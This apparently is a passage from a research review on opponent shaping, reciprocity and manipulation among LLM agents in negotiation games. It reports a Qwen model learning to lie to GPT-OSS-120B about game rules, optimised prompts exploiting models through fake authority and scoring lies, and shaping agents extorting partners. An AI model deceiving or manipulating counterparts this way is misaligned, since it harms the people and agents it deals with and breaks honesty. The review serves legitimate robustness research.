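Opponent shaping began with LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ are its partner's parameters. A LOLA learner instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the update the partner would make next if it followed only its own payoff. Because that update depends on how the learner plays, the learner can choose θ₁ partly to influence it.

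The running game shows what this changes. Let *r* again be how much more likely a player is to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after it defects. For the partner of a player with a given *r*, a cooperative move costs 1 point now and brings back 3*r* points one round later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the partner gains 2.7*r* − 1 by cooperating. If the learner's *r* is 0.2, this is −0.46, and the partner learns to defect. If the learner raises its *r* to 0.5, it becomes +0.35, and the partner learns to cooperate. LOLA credits the learner for turning the partner around by adding this term to its update:

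(∇θ₂V₁)ᵀ · ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂ · η

The first factor measures how much the learner would gain from each change in the partner's parameters. The second measures how the learner's parameters alter the partner's next update, and η sets the size of that update.

Foerster and colleagues tested this on simple players, each defined by the same five cooperation probabilities as in the mixed-pool experiments. Mutual cooperation was worth −1 and mutual defection −2. Over 50 runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had not built in this strategy and were surprised when it reappeared.

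LOLA needs a lot of computation because the second factor is a matrix with one entry for every pair of parameters, one from each player. Two players with five parameters each need 25 entries, while two language models with ten million trainable parameters each would need 100 trillion. The sampled version of LOLA builds the matrix from products of two vectors, so a programmer can avoid writing it out, and Foerster and colleagues claimed that this version scales to large networks. Their recurrent network had only 32 hidden units, though, and the sampled estimates are noisy. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that LOLA also requires the partner's learning rule and accounts for only one update ahead.

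LOLA also needs the partner's parameters. In the Coin Game, two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid, and when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they collected were their own colour. When they had to estimate the parameters from observed moves, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% for agents that take any coin they can reach.

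LOLA's assumptions are also inconsistent when two LOLA learners meet, because each treats the other as an ordinary learner that isn't trying to shape it. *COLA* (2022) describes this as "arrogant" behaviour and proposes a version of LOLA in which the players' assumptions about each other agree.

### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduces a later method, Advantage Alignment, that does not need the imagined update. It assumes that the partner tries to maximise its own return, and that the probability of the partner choosing a move rises exponentially with the return it expects from that move. If both assumptions hold, the learner can influence the partner's choices by changing the return the partner can expect from each move.

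Suppose that the partner's move in round *k* was good for the learner. The learner would like more such moves, so it should make them pay. By then it can do so only in later rounds, by choosing moves that are good for the partner. If the partner's move was bad for the learner, the learner should make it costly in the same way. Written as a formula, the learner's update in round *t* uses this weight in place of its ordinary advantage:

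A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k), summed over past rounds k

A₁(t) is that ordinary advantage, and A₂(t) is the partner's. The sum measures how well the learner has done lately, with recent rounds counting most. γ is the discount factor, previously written δ, and β sets the strength of the added term. When β = 0, the formula reduces to payoff-only training.

If a cooperative move is worth −0.5 to the agent and +1.5 to its partner, payoff-only training gives it a weight of −0.5 whatever happened before. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and an agent's advantage of +2 in the previous round, the discounted sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the added term is 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.43, and the weight becomes +1.93. If the previous advantage was −2, the added term is −2.43 and the weight is −2.93. The table also includes a defecting move, which has the opposite effects.

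| Agent's advantage one round ago | Weight on the cooperative move | Weight on the defecting move |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1.93 | −1.93 |
| −2 | −2.93 | +2.93 |

Training therefore makes cooperation more likely after good rounds and less likely after bad ones. The history of the game is part of the agent's input, and training with these weights teaches the agent to base its moves on that history. It does not need to do this arithmetic while it plays.

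The weights also allow forgiveness. If the agent had an advantage of −2 two rounds ago and +2 in the last round, the sum is 0.18, and the cooperative move still gets a weight of −0.26. A second good round raises the weight to +2.15. With these numbers, the update favours resuming cooperation after two good rounds, whereas tit-for-tat resumes after one.

Duque and colleagues prove that the added term is zero when both players are at a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't disturb stable cooperation. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the term doesn't push two permanent defectors out of it. The method therefore has to establish cooperation before both players settle into defection.

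With small networks, the method usually produced reciprocity. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents came close to tit-for-tat over ten random seeds. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and permanent defectors did not exploit them. In a sample from a simplified negotiation game, a predecessor of Split No-Comm, they started with greedy claims and gradually moved to cooperation, so agents that learn to reciprocate this way may not start out generous.

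The formula uses the partner's advantages, so the training program must have access to both players' rewards, though the trained agent doesn't need them when it plays. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) tries to get the same result using only the agent's own reward and a model of its opponent. It studies only two-player games because any defection must then come from the one opponent, so the agent knows whom to punish.

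Larger groups make this harder for Advantage Alignment. The version for several players in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) replaces A₂(t) with the sum of all the other players' advantages, but it still has a single record of how the agent has done, so a loss caused by one player lowers the weight on moves that help any of them. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that a method in which agents pass on gossip about each other clearly beat LOLA and another opponent-shaping method in a ten-player game. But the evidence is mixed. Duque and colleagues beat their baselines in a seven-player harvesting game, though their score came from the best of ten runs.

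### Adapting the method to a language model

Piche and colleagues, including Duque and Aghajohari, applied Advantage Alignment to language models, but they needed a different way to estimate the advantages. One standard method trains a second network to predict returns, which has often been unstable with language models. Another samples many continuations of each prompt and compares them. In a repeated game, the prompt contains all the previous rounds, so almost every prompt is different and needs its own set of continuations, which multiplies the computation.

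This is why they compare whole games that share a random seed. In Trust-and-Split, for example, two greedy agents each get 50 points in a round where they have the high value and 5 in a round where they have the low value. An agent that has the high value in eight rounds out of ten ends with 410 points, and one that has it in two rounds ends with 140, although both played identically. If all the games in a group deal the same hands, this luck cancels out when the program subtracts the average of the other games, and the remaining difference comes from the agents' own choices.

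All the tokens an agent writes in a round get the same weight. In Trust-and-Split, the message and the claim therefore get the same credit, even if only one of them affected the outcome.

Piche and colleagues also kept their store of older opponents, so that an agent meets more than one style of play.

The strength β also needs tuning. If it is too small, agents become greedy, as in payoff-only training. If it is too large, agents can gain credit by doing badly, because the agent's poor record and the partner's loss are both negative, so their product is positive. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably prevented greedy play in each game, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. They tuned the method on the same games they tested it on, so a new game may need further tuning.

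### How the trained agents played

The table shows average points per round for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over eight training runs. The cooperators and defectors are the same as in the earlier match-ups between those two types.

| Game | Opponent | Trained agent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | Copy of itself | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Split No-Comm | Defector | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Split No-Comm | Unconditional cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 |
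| Trust-and-Split | Copy of itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Trust-and-Split | Defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Trust-and-Split | Unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against defectors, the agents did almost as well as another defector would have, and much better than unconditional cooperators did. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with themselves and with cooperators and, like tit-for-tat, lost to defectors only in the first round.

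Sample games show similar behaviour. In Split No-Comm, after the other player made a greedy claim in round two, one agent claimed everything in rounds three and four, then went back to cooperating. In Trust-and-Split, most agents learned to claim nearly all the coins when they had the high value and nearly none when they had the low value.

Prompting a model to reciprocate would be simpler than training it to do so. Piche and colleagues gave the untrained model a prompt that explained tit-for-tat for each game, including what counted as cooperating and defecting. The model roughly followed this strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, where it amounts to copying the letter the other player last chose. It did not achieve robust cooperation in the two splitting games, where it had to judge whether a claim had been greedy and turn that judgment into numbers.

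The trained agents' main weakness is that they exploit unconditional cooperators. In Split No-Comm they scored about 31 points a round more than these partners. Some of this gap comes from two of the eight training runs, which failed and produced greedy agents. If those two agents played like permanent defectors and the other six cooperated fully, the cooperators would have averaged about 113 points. They averaged 102.7, so the other six agents must also have exploited them, which lowered the cooperators' scores against them by about 13 points a round.

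In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents took advantage of the cooperators but earned 5 points a round less against them than a cooperator earns with another cooperator.

The formula plausibly explains this behaviour. Advantages measure results against what the agent could expect, and a partner that always cooperates never does better than expected. The record of past rounds therefore stays near zero and the added term almost disappears, leaving the agent's own payoff, which favours taking more. In self-play, the partner's retaliation would make this unprofitable, but an unconditional cooperator does not retaliate. The agents also had little practice with such a partner, because they had trained only with copies and older versions of themselves.

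### Which parts of the method mattered

Piche and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained three runs of each version. The table shows the average points per round in self-play.

| Version | Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without older opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the shared-seed baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
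| Without the alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the alignment term made a large difference in every game. In Split No-Comm, agents trained without older opponents became greedy. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained without them did slightly better, and their results varied much less between runs. With three runs per version, one failure can produce such a difference, so the table does not show that older opponents either help or do harm in that game.

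Without the shared seed, learning in Trust-and-Split stalled near the untrained model's level of play. The hands in that game are private and the agents talk, so a single game is weak evidence of whether a move was good. The prisoner's dilemma has no random events, so all its games already start from the same conditions and a shared seed could not matter.

### A selfish learner against the frozen agent

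Piche and colleagues also ran the harder robustness test, in which a new model trains to maximize only its own payoff against the frozen agent. Over eight runs, the new model did not find a way to exploit the frozen agent and learned to cooperate. When they replaced the frozen agent with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, running with low reasoning effort, the new model's reward rose steadily in Trust-and-Split while GPT-OSS-120B's fell.

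The learner was the same kind of payoff-only learner that becomes greedy in self-play, but it had a different partner. A partner that retaliates penalizes greed, and the size of the penalty depends on the game. The next table is calculated from the payoffs, assuming a partner that cooperates, claims everything for one round after a greedy move, and then cooperates again.

| Game | Gain from one greedy round | Loss in the next round | Discount factor above which greed does not pay |
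|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-and-Split | 2.5 | 25 | 0.10 |
| Split No-Comm | 14.2 | 59.2 | 0.24 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a 5-point temptation | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

In Trust-and-Split, a greedy player gains very little even before its partner retaliates, so modest retaliation is enough to make a learner prefer cooperation. Resisting exploitation is therefore easier for a frozen agent in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

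### Runs that failed

Two of the eight runs in Split No-Comm stayed at the level of permanent defection, as did two in Trust-and-Split, and one run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. Piche and colleagues trace the poor runs to a technical fault in which the probabilities the model assigned to its words when generating a game drifted away from those used in the update. The updates became unreliable, and the model stopped following the required answer format. It then had to regenerate many answers, which left time for fewer updates.

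If this diagnosis is right, better engineering could rescue some of these runs. But the diagnosis explains only why training went wrong, not why the agents ended up greedy. The Nash result may help explain that, because once two agents steadily defect against each other, the alignment term no longer gives them a reason to change.

The method also failed when Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the prompt and settings they had used for Qwen. In all three runs, the model's word choices became much more random after about 400 training steps, and its answers became malformed. They did not tune the settings for Olmo, so the method might still work on that model. The positive results come from only one model family, Qwen-2.5, whereas payoff-only training led to greedy play in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

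### Cooperation from a mixed pool of partners

Advantage Alignment builds the partner's learning into the update. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google argue that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need this if the partners are varied enough. Their players are small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units, not language models. Each learner plays 100-round games against the mix of partners described earlier, which includes other learners and simple players with randomly chosen habits. The learner isn't told who its partner is, so it has to work that out from the partner's moves.

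Agents learned to cooperate in this mixed pool under two algorithms, each run with ten random seeds. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the course of the game and then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead before each move.

The explanation depends on extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter makes cooperation the partner's best reply but keeps more of the gains for itself. In the running game, a player can do this by cooperating with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. In a long game, the partner's best reply is then to always cooperate, which earns it an average of 2.14 points a round, compared with 1 point for mutual defection. The extorter averages 3.29 points, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

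Weis and colleagues studied how cooperation develops in separate experiments. They first trained an agent only against the simple players. The trained agent could identify its opponent's strategy and move towards the best reply within the 100 rounds of a game, without any change to its parameters.

They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort its partner because the partner would adapt to whatever it did. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 point a round in their payoff table. The new A2C agent earned about 1.25 and the new predictive agent about 0.9, and each earned more than its partner.

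In the last experiment, two extorters trained against each other and became more cooperative, both within each game and from one update to the next. The 5/7 strategy shows how this can happen. If both players use it, they eventually defect in the same round, and after that neither ever cooperates again. Each then gets 1 point per round but could average 2.14 by cooperating steadily, so each has an incentive to cooperate more. As both do so, their payoffs approach the 3 points of mutual cooperation.

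Two ablations support this account. Agents trained only against other learners, with no simple players in the pool, ended in mutual defection. So did agents trained in the mixed pool but told at the start of each game what kind of partner they had. An agent with this information does not need to adapt during the game, so a partner cannot extort it by exploiting its adaptation.

The process was less stable with A2C. In the last experiment, pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation, but some later went back to defecting, depending on the random seed. This did not happen in the mixed pool, perhaps because the simple players kept giving the agents a reason to adapt.

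Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could work for large models, which already adapt to what is in their prompt and train on varied data. None of these experiments tested that, and there are reasons for doubt. A model can adapt to a partner without finding the best reply. The small language models that Liu and colleagues tested reacted to past defections even in a stated last round, when past moves did not affect which choice had the higher payoff. When Piche and colleagues removed the alignment term, playing against earlier versions of the agent did not by itself prevent greedy play. But those versions are a much narrower set of partners than players with random habits, and ten rounds leave little time to identify a partner and respond.

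### When only one side does the shaping

In LOLA, Advantage Alignment and the mixed pool, cooperation emerged when both players could influence each other. When only one player could influence the other, even the original LOLA learner earned more than its opponent, an ordinary learner (−1.28 a round versus −1.54), though both did better than the −1.99 that two ordinary learners got.

Garcia Segura and colleagues made the difference in roles as large as possible with their ShapeLLM method. They used the same two-billion-parameter Gemma model and the same payoffs as Tennant and colleagues. One copy, the ordinary learner, updates its parameters after each 20-round episode to increase its payoff. The other copy, the shaper, keeps its parameters fixed for five such episodes and then updates them to increase its total payoff over all five. The shaper's prompt shows the last round and a running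 count of the four possible outcomes since the first episode, so it can track changes in its partner's behavior. It needs no access to the partner's parameters or learning rule.

Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, earning 1 point each. When a shaper replaced one of them, it averaged 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10, over five random seeds. This is much more extreme than the extortion in the earlier example, because the partner would have earned more by always defecting. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it again gradually.

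A learner that cooperates for 0.10 points a round is clearly not playing a best reply, possibly because it had stopped experimenting. If it cooperates almost every time, its training data contain hardly any defections, so the update has little evidence that defecting would earn more. How seriously to take the figure therefore depends partly on whether the learner would have recovered with longer training or more random exploration.

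The result did hold when Garcia Segura and colleagues chose different move labels so that the partner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper still averaged between 3.95 and 3.99 points. Its longer memory did not explain its advantage, because two ordinary learners still ended with 1 point each when one of them also saw a count of the outcomes in the current episode. The shaper seems to do better because it sees its partner change between updates and is rewarded for the whole sequence.

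The same method produced cooperation when the shaper's reward favoured it. In a stag hunt, where 90% of the ordinary pairs settled on hunting hares, pairs with a shaper hunted the stag together and averaged 3.96 points each. When a prisoner's dilemma was changed to give the shaper 6 points instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, with its partner's payoffs unchanged, all runs ended in mutual cooperation and the partner averaged 2.86 points. But when the shaper's reward was the sum of both players' points, it cooperated while its partner defected, as expected from the earlier calculations for summed rewards.

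These experiments used one small model, single-token answers and games with two moves. Their practical importance depends on whether developers keep training agents on data from the agents' interactions. A shaper can change a partner's parameters only if the partner is still learning, and Piche and colleagues tested their agents' robustness only after freezing them. An agent that retaliates reliably when frozen could still stop doing so if its owner later retrained it on games against a shaper.

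## Can a cooperative agent be talked into a bad deal?

The agents that Piche and colleagues trained to reciprocate respond to their partner's actions. In Trust-and-Split, the coin game with private hands, a player must rely on its partner's messages to learn who values the coins more before it makes its claim. The partner can therefore take coins by sending a false message, without making any move that looks like defection.

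### A lie about rock, paper, scissors

Piche and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to increase its own score against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, which limits how much it reasons before answering. The Qwen model gained at the larger model's expense, partly by lying. Across three random seeds, it played badly at first, began to exploit its partner after about 50 training steps, and then kept widening its lead.

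The learner lied about which hand wins. For example, when GPT-OSS-120B had rock and the learner had scissors, GPT-OSS-120B valued the coins more. The learner sometimes wrote that scissors beat rock, concluded that it had the high value, and told GPT-OSS-120B to claim less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the transcript that Piche and colleagues examined, it spent its reasoning on arithmetic and did not consider whether its partner might be deceiving it. The learner was trained only on its own score, and it learned to use the lie because doing so raised that score.

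The table shows one round in which the learner has the low value, calculated from the rules of the game.

| What happens | Learner | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest and leave the coins to the higher value | 0 | 100 |
| Both claim all ten coins | 5 | 50 |
| The learner lies and the partner leaves it all the coins | 10 | 0 |

A lie that the partner fully believes earns the learner only 5 points more than mutual greed, but it costs the partner another 50.

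Piche and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, also at low reasoning effort. Exploitation began after about 150 steps and followed the same pattern. They ran only one seed because they had limited access to the model. The result shows that the problem isn't unique to GPT-OSS-120B, but a single run is weak evidence of how often training would produce it.

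Piche and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B as too cooperative, which is part of the explanation. A player that cares only about its points in the current round does best by claiming all ten coins whatever the other player says, so a lie about the hands can't hurt it. GPT-OSS-120B was willing to leave the coins to the player who valued them more, so its claim depended on the message. But it also failed to check the message against a rule that any language model can state, and a cooperative player that had checked would have kept the coins.

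### Why retaliation does not stop it at once

Tit-for-tat depends only on the partner's last move, which nobody can misreport in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, a player can lie about its own hand, and its partner finds out only at the end of the round, by which time the partner may have lost 100 points. If the partner retaliates by claiming everything for one round, it recovers 2.5 points on average.

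Retaliation can still discourage the next lie. A low-value player who lies to a cooperative partner earns 10 points, while honesty would earn 0. If the partner then claims all the coins for one round, the liar loses 25 points on average. With the training discount factor of 0.96, lying increases the player's expected return unless the partner catches and punishes more than about 42% of lies.

A lie about the rules is harder to catch than a lie about a hand. At the end of the round, both players see that one had rock and claimed nothing, while the other had scissors and claimed ten coins. If the player with rock still believes that scissors beat rock, this looks like cooperation, because the coins went to what it thinks is the better hand. The deceived player has no reason to retaliate, and the liar can use the same lie again. In a single deal with a stranger, even a player who catches the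 lie can't retaliate, because there is no next round.

The frozen agent that had learned to reciprocate did withstand a new payoff-only learner, which presumably could also have lied to it. Piche and colleagues credit the agent's tit-for-tat-like play, but the agent had also trained on the game itself, whereas GPT-OSS-120B knew the game only from its prompt. The trained agent may have resisted because it knew the ranking of the hands well, in which case it could still fall for a lie about something it had not practised.

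Neither Piche and colleagues nor the groups below wrote manipulative messages to send to a model fine-tuned to cooperate. The groups below all studied models without that training, so applying their results to trained cooperators is an inference.

### Opponents that search for profitable messages

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four economic games against GPT-5.2, whose prompt described a strategy that a search program had optimised for profit. The program wrote variations of the prompt, played each against the target model, kept the ones that earned the most and repeated this five times. It never received examples of attacks or a judgement about whether a message was deceptive.

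In the ultimatum game, two players negotiate how to split 100 points, and each has a cost of 30. A deal leaves 40 points of profit to share, and both get 0 if they don't agree. The table gives average profits over 20 games.

| Target model | Opponent before the search | Opponent after the search | Target after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
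| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

Before the search, the profit was split about equally. Afterwards, every target lost points on average, although it could have refused the deal and lost nothing. For the first five models, the two profits add up to 40, so they accepted a deal in every game. For GPT-5.2 they add up to 26, so it must have refused in 7 of the 20 games. In the other 13, it lost about 20 points per deal, nearly as much as the weakest models.

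GPT-OSS-120B gave up the most in all four games. In one game, two players can fund a project that costs 100 points and is worth 70 to each of them. GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole 100 every time, while its opponent paid nothing. As a seller with a cost of 40, it accepted an average price of about 20.

The successful messages relied on urgency, invented procedures, false claims of authority and lies about the game's scoring. The Qwen learner found the same kind of scoring lie in Trust-and-Split. Wang and colleagues stress that the opponent did not mainly use the techniques that security filters look for, though several groups of messages contained fake official instructions.

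The targets lost because they misjudged what a deal was worth to them. Excessive goodwill cannot explain their losses, since all of them had instructions to maximise their own payoff. Cooperative training gives a model no obvious protection against this error. It may add a second weakness, because an agent that cares about its partner's outcome, or reciprocates apparent concessions, must rely on information the partner can falsify.

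A developer can also train a persuader directly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models with reinforcement learning and rewarded them only for shifting a listener's beliefs. Fabrications per game more than quadrupled. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), three small open models became better persuaders than GPT-5-mini after 100 training steps. Their listeners were mathematical models of how people update their beliefs, so the result doesn't show that they could persuade people or other language models. But together with the Qwen learner's success against a much larger model, the result suggests that a persuader need not be larger or generally more capable than its target.

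### Is a good persuader also hard to persuade?

*AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) tested whether models that negotiate well also defend themselves well. In each game, one of eight models played a friendly salesperson or fundraiser, and another played a consumer who had just won $100 and wanted to keep it. Each pair played five games in each arrangement of roles, for 280 games of up to ten turns. A separate copy of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the eight models, judged when the consumer had handed over money. The researchers checked 45 games by hand and found no errors.

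The persuaders extracted about $20 on average. The best defender, GPT-5.2, gave up about $4, and the weakest, Mixtral 8×7B, gave up about $37. GPT-5.2 ranked fifth as a persuader, and DeepSeek V3.2, the best persuader, ranked fifth as a defender. The rank correlation between the two skills was 0.33, where 1 means identical rankings.

Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that persuasive skill and resistance to persuasion are largely independent, but eight models are too few to establish this. An approximate 95% interval for the rank correlation runs from −0.5 to 0.8, and their alternative measure, which uses the scores themselves, gives 0.63. It is safer for a developer to test resistance than to infer it from persuasive skill.

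The consumer in this game had nothing to gain from the persuader, so the best response was always to give nothing. A cooperative agent has a harder task, because it must accept good proposals as well as reject bad ones. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measured both abilities on difficult factual questions, 56% of which GPT-4o initially answered correctly. Three turns of misleading arguments led it to abandon about half of its correct answers, while three turns of arguments for the right answer led it to correct 85% of its mistakes. It could therefore tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but it still often gave in to the bad ones. GPT-4o is an older model, and the test used factual questions with no money at stake.

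Resistance also depends on how much the persuader has trained against the agent. GPT-5.2 lost almost nothing to the salespeople, who had not trained against it, but accepted losing deals from the opponent that Wang and colleagues optimised against it. The games differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but a good score against ordinary persuaders is still weak evidence that a model is safe against one that can practise on it.

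Knowing that a partner was honest in other tasks may not help much either. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in each of five tasks, including bargaining, sales and debate. The rankings were nearly uncorrelated across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.055. The most manipulative model in debate was the least manipulative in sales.

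### Adding rules and training with deceptive partners

The easiest remedy is to tell the model about its past mistakes. Wang and colleagues collected a target model's worst games, had the model summarise them as a short list of rules, and added the list to its prompt. In the ultimatum game, all six models then made a profit against the same opponent, from 1.6 points for MiniMax-M2.5 to 9.3 for GPT-5.2. The rules stopped the worst deals, but these profits are still less than half of the roughly 20 points the models would get from an even split.

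This test was easy because the opponent had not adapted to the new rules. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that most of the improved models also held up against a newly optimised opponent, while a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair. They propose carrying out these rounds through training, alternately improving the attacker and the target.

That would give reciprocal agents practice with lies, which their self-play probably lacked. Payoff-only players in Trust-and-Split told each other the truth but ignored what they heard, so neither had anything to gain by lying. The learner began to lie when its partner was willing to act on its messages. Copies of a greedy agent are therefore poor practice partners for learning to detect lies. A useful practice partner would first have to train against an agent that trusts its messages.

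Training only with liars could also teach an agent to ignore every message. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) addresses a similar problem for factual questions by training models to recognise persuasive tactics while keeping their correct answers. This training is easier to set up for facts because the trainer knows the right answer in advance. Whether to accept an offer depends on what the other side really values and may do next. The trainer might know this in a simulated game, but the agent does not.

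### Checking claims against facts

In the games that Sakhawat and Sadab ran, consumers who asked for proof or credentials lost less money, and such requests had a correlation of 0.38 with a successful defence. Explicit refusals had a slightly negative correlation with it (−0.14). Sakhawat and Sadab suggest that a refusal invites another argument, while a request for proof interrupts the conversation. A simpler explanation may be that the persuaders had only text and could not produce any evidence, so asking for it delayed payment indefinitely. In a real negotiation an honest partner could meet the request, so it would be useful for more than stalling.

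Checks can also make lying unprofitable. In the bargaining game of Zaman and colleagues, two copies of a model each state how much they value 100 tokens, and the tokens are divided in proportion to the stated values, so overstating brings more tokens. The researchers subtracted a penalty for false statements. When the penalty was 250 points, more than any lie could earn, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without a reasoning mode, hardly changed. Across all six models, the penalty had about twice as much effect on lying as instructions that ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it.

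This remedy applies to the liar and requires someone who knows the true values. Trust-and-Split reveals the hands, so a designer could automatically deduct points for lying about them. Companies rarely reveal the lowest price they would have accepted, even after a deal. In business negotiations, an agent can check claims about public facts, prices or contract terms, but not its partner's private valuation.

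Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tried a milder form of checking in a simulated competition over a shared natural resource. Agents could announce whom they planned to attack and then do something else, and some did so without permission to lie. Showing agents the true level of the resource reduced lying and slowed depletion. Showing them whether their neighbours had kept to earlier announcements also slowed depletion. With this information, the agents still competed and deceived one another.

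### Would more reasoning help?

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano were running at low reasoning effort when the learners exploited them, so the natural next test is to repeat the training against them at high effort. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. However, Sakhawat and Sadab found no significant relationship between resistance and a model's price or the length of text it can process, which are rough indicators of scale.

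In the transcript, GPT-OSS-120B calculated the consequences of a false premise, and longer calculations from the same premise would have given the same answer. This suggests that questioning the premise may matter more than reasoning for longer, though higher effort would help if it led the model to do so. The learner would also have to train again against the more careful model, because a victim that sees through one lie may still believe another.

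An agent that cannot check claims has to choose between trusting everyone and trusting no one, and in Trust-and-Split the better choice depends on how many partners lie. Trust earns 50 points a round with an honest partner and 0 with a skilled liar. Always claiming everything earns 27.5 with a liar, and about the same with an honest partner once that partner starts retaliating. Trust is therefore better as long as fewer than 45% of partners are liars. If one in ten lies, the trusting agent averages 45 points a round and the agent that always claims everything averages 27.5. An agent that could recognise every lie before making its claim would average 47.75. Checking would then add only 2.75 points a round on average, but 27.5 points a round with a liar.

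## How do cooperative agents fare in groups with selfish members?

Retaliation works in a two-player game because it affects only the player who provoked it. Tit-for-tat relies on this, as do the reciprocal agents that Piche and colleagues trained. In a group, a player who retaliates by no longer cooperating usually harms everyone, including members who did nothing wrong.

### One free-rider among five

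The public goods game from *CoopEval* extends easily to five players with 1 unit each. The group still shares 1.5 times what its members contribute, so each contributed unit returns 0.3 to every player, including the contributor.

| Number of contributors | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | – | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
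| 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Suppose four players contribute and one does not. If one contributor retaliates by keeping its unit in the next round, the free-rider loses 0.3, but so does each of the three remaining contributors. The retaliator gains 0.7, so it looks like a second free-rider to the rest of the group. The original free-rider still gets 1.9, more than the 1.5 it would get if everyone contributed. Its payoff falls below 1.5 only if at least three of the four contributors stop at the same time.

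In theory, a coordinated threat can deter free-riding. If the other four players in a group of five will stop contributing for good after any free-riding, a free-rider gains 0.7 once and then loses 0.5 in every later round. Contributing is the better choice when the discount factor is above 7/12 (about 0.58). The threshold is 1/2 for three players and approaches 2/3 as the group grows, so patience isn't the main obstacle. The threat is fragile because a single mistake can trigger it. If each player fails to contribute by mistake 1% of the time, the first mistake comes after about 20 rounds on average with five players, compared with about 50 with two.

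Tolerating the free-rider can be the better choice. The four contributors get 1.2 each, more than the 1.0 they would get if nobody contributed. With two free-riders, the contributors get 0.9 each, which is less than if nobody contributed.

Players could also penalise the free-rider directly. If each of the four contributors gives up 0.1 to take 0.2 from the free-rider, the free-rider ends with 1.4 and would have done better by contributing. But a contributor who leaves the punishing to the others saves 0.1, and with only three punishers the free-rider ends with 1.6, which is more than it would have got by contributing. Game theorists call a contributor who doesn't punish a second-order free-rider, and Tewolde and colleagues give players who always cooperate as an example. An unconditional cooperator can be exploited, and it also weakens the punishment that protects everyone else.

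*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) simulated punishment in the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally and each member is tempted to order the expensive dish. The language-model agents followed strategies assigned by the researchers, some of which punish defectors and agents that fail to punish. When punishment costs were higher, the population shifted completely to cooperative strategies. The result shows that models can carry out a punishment rule, but since the strategies were assigned, it doesn't show that a cooperative model would choose to punish.

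### Populations of strategies written by models

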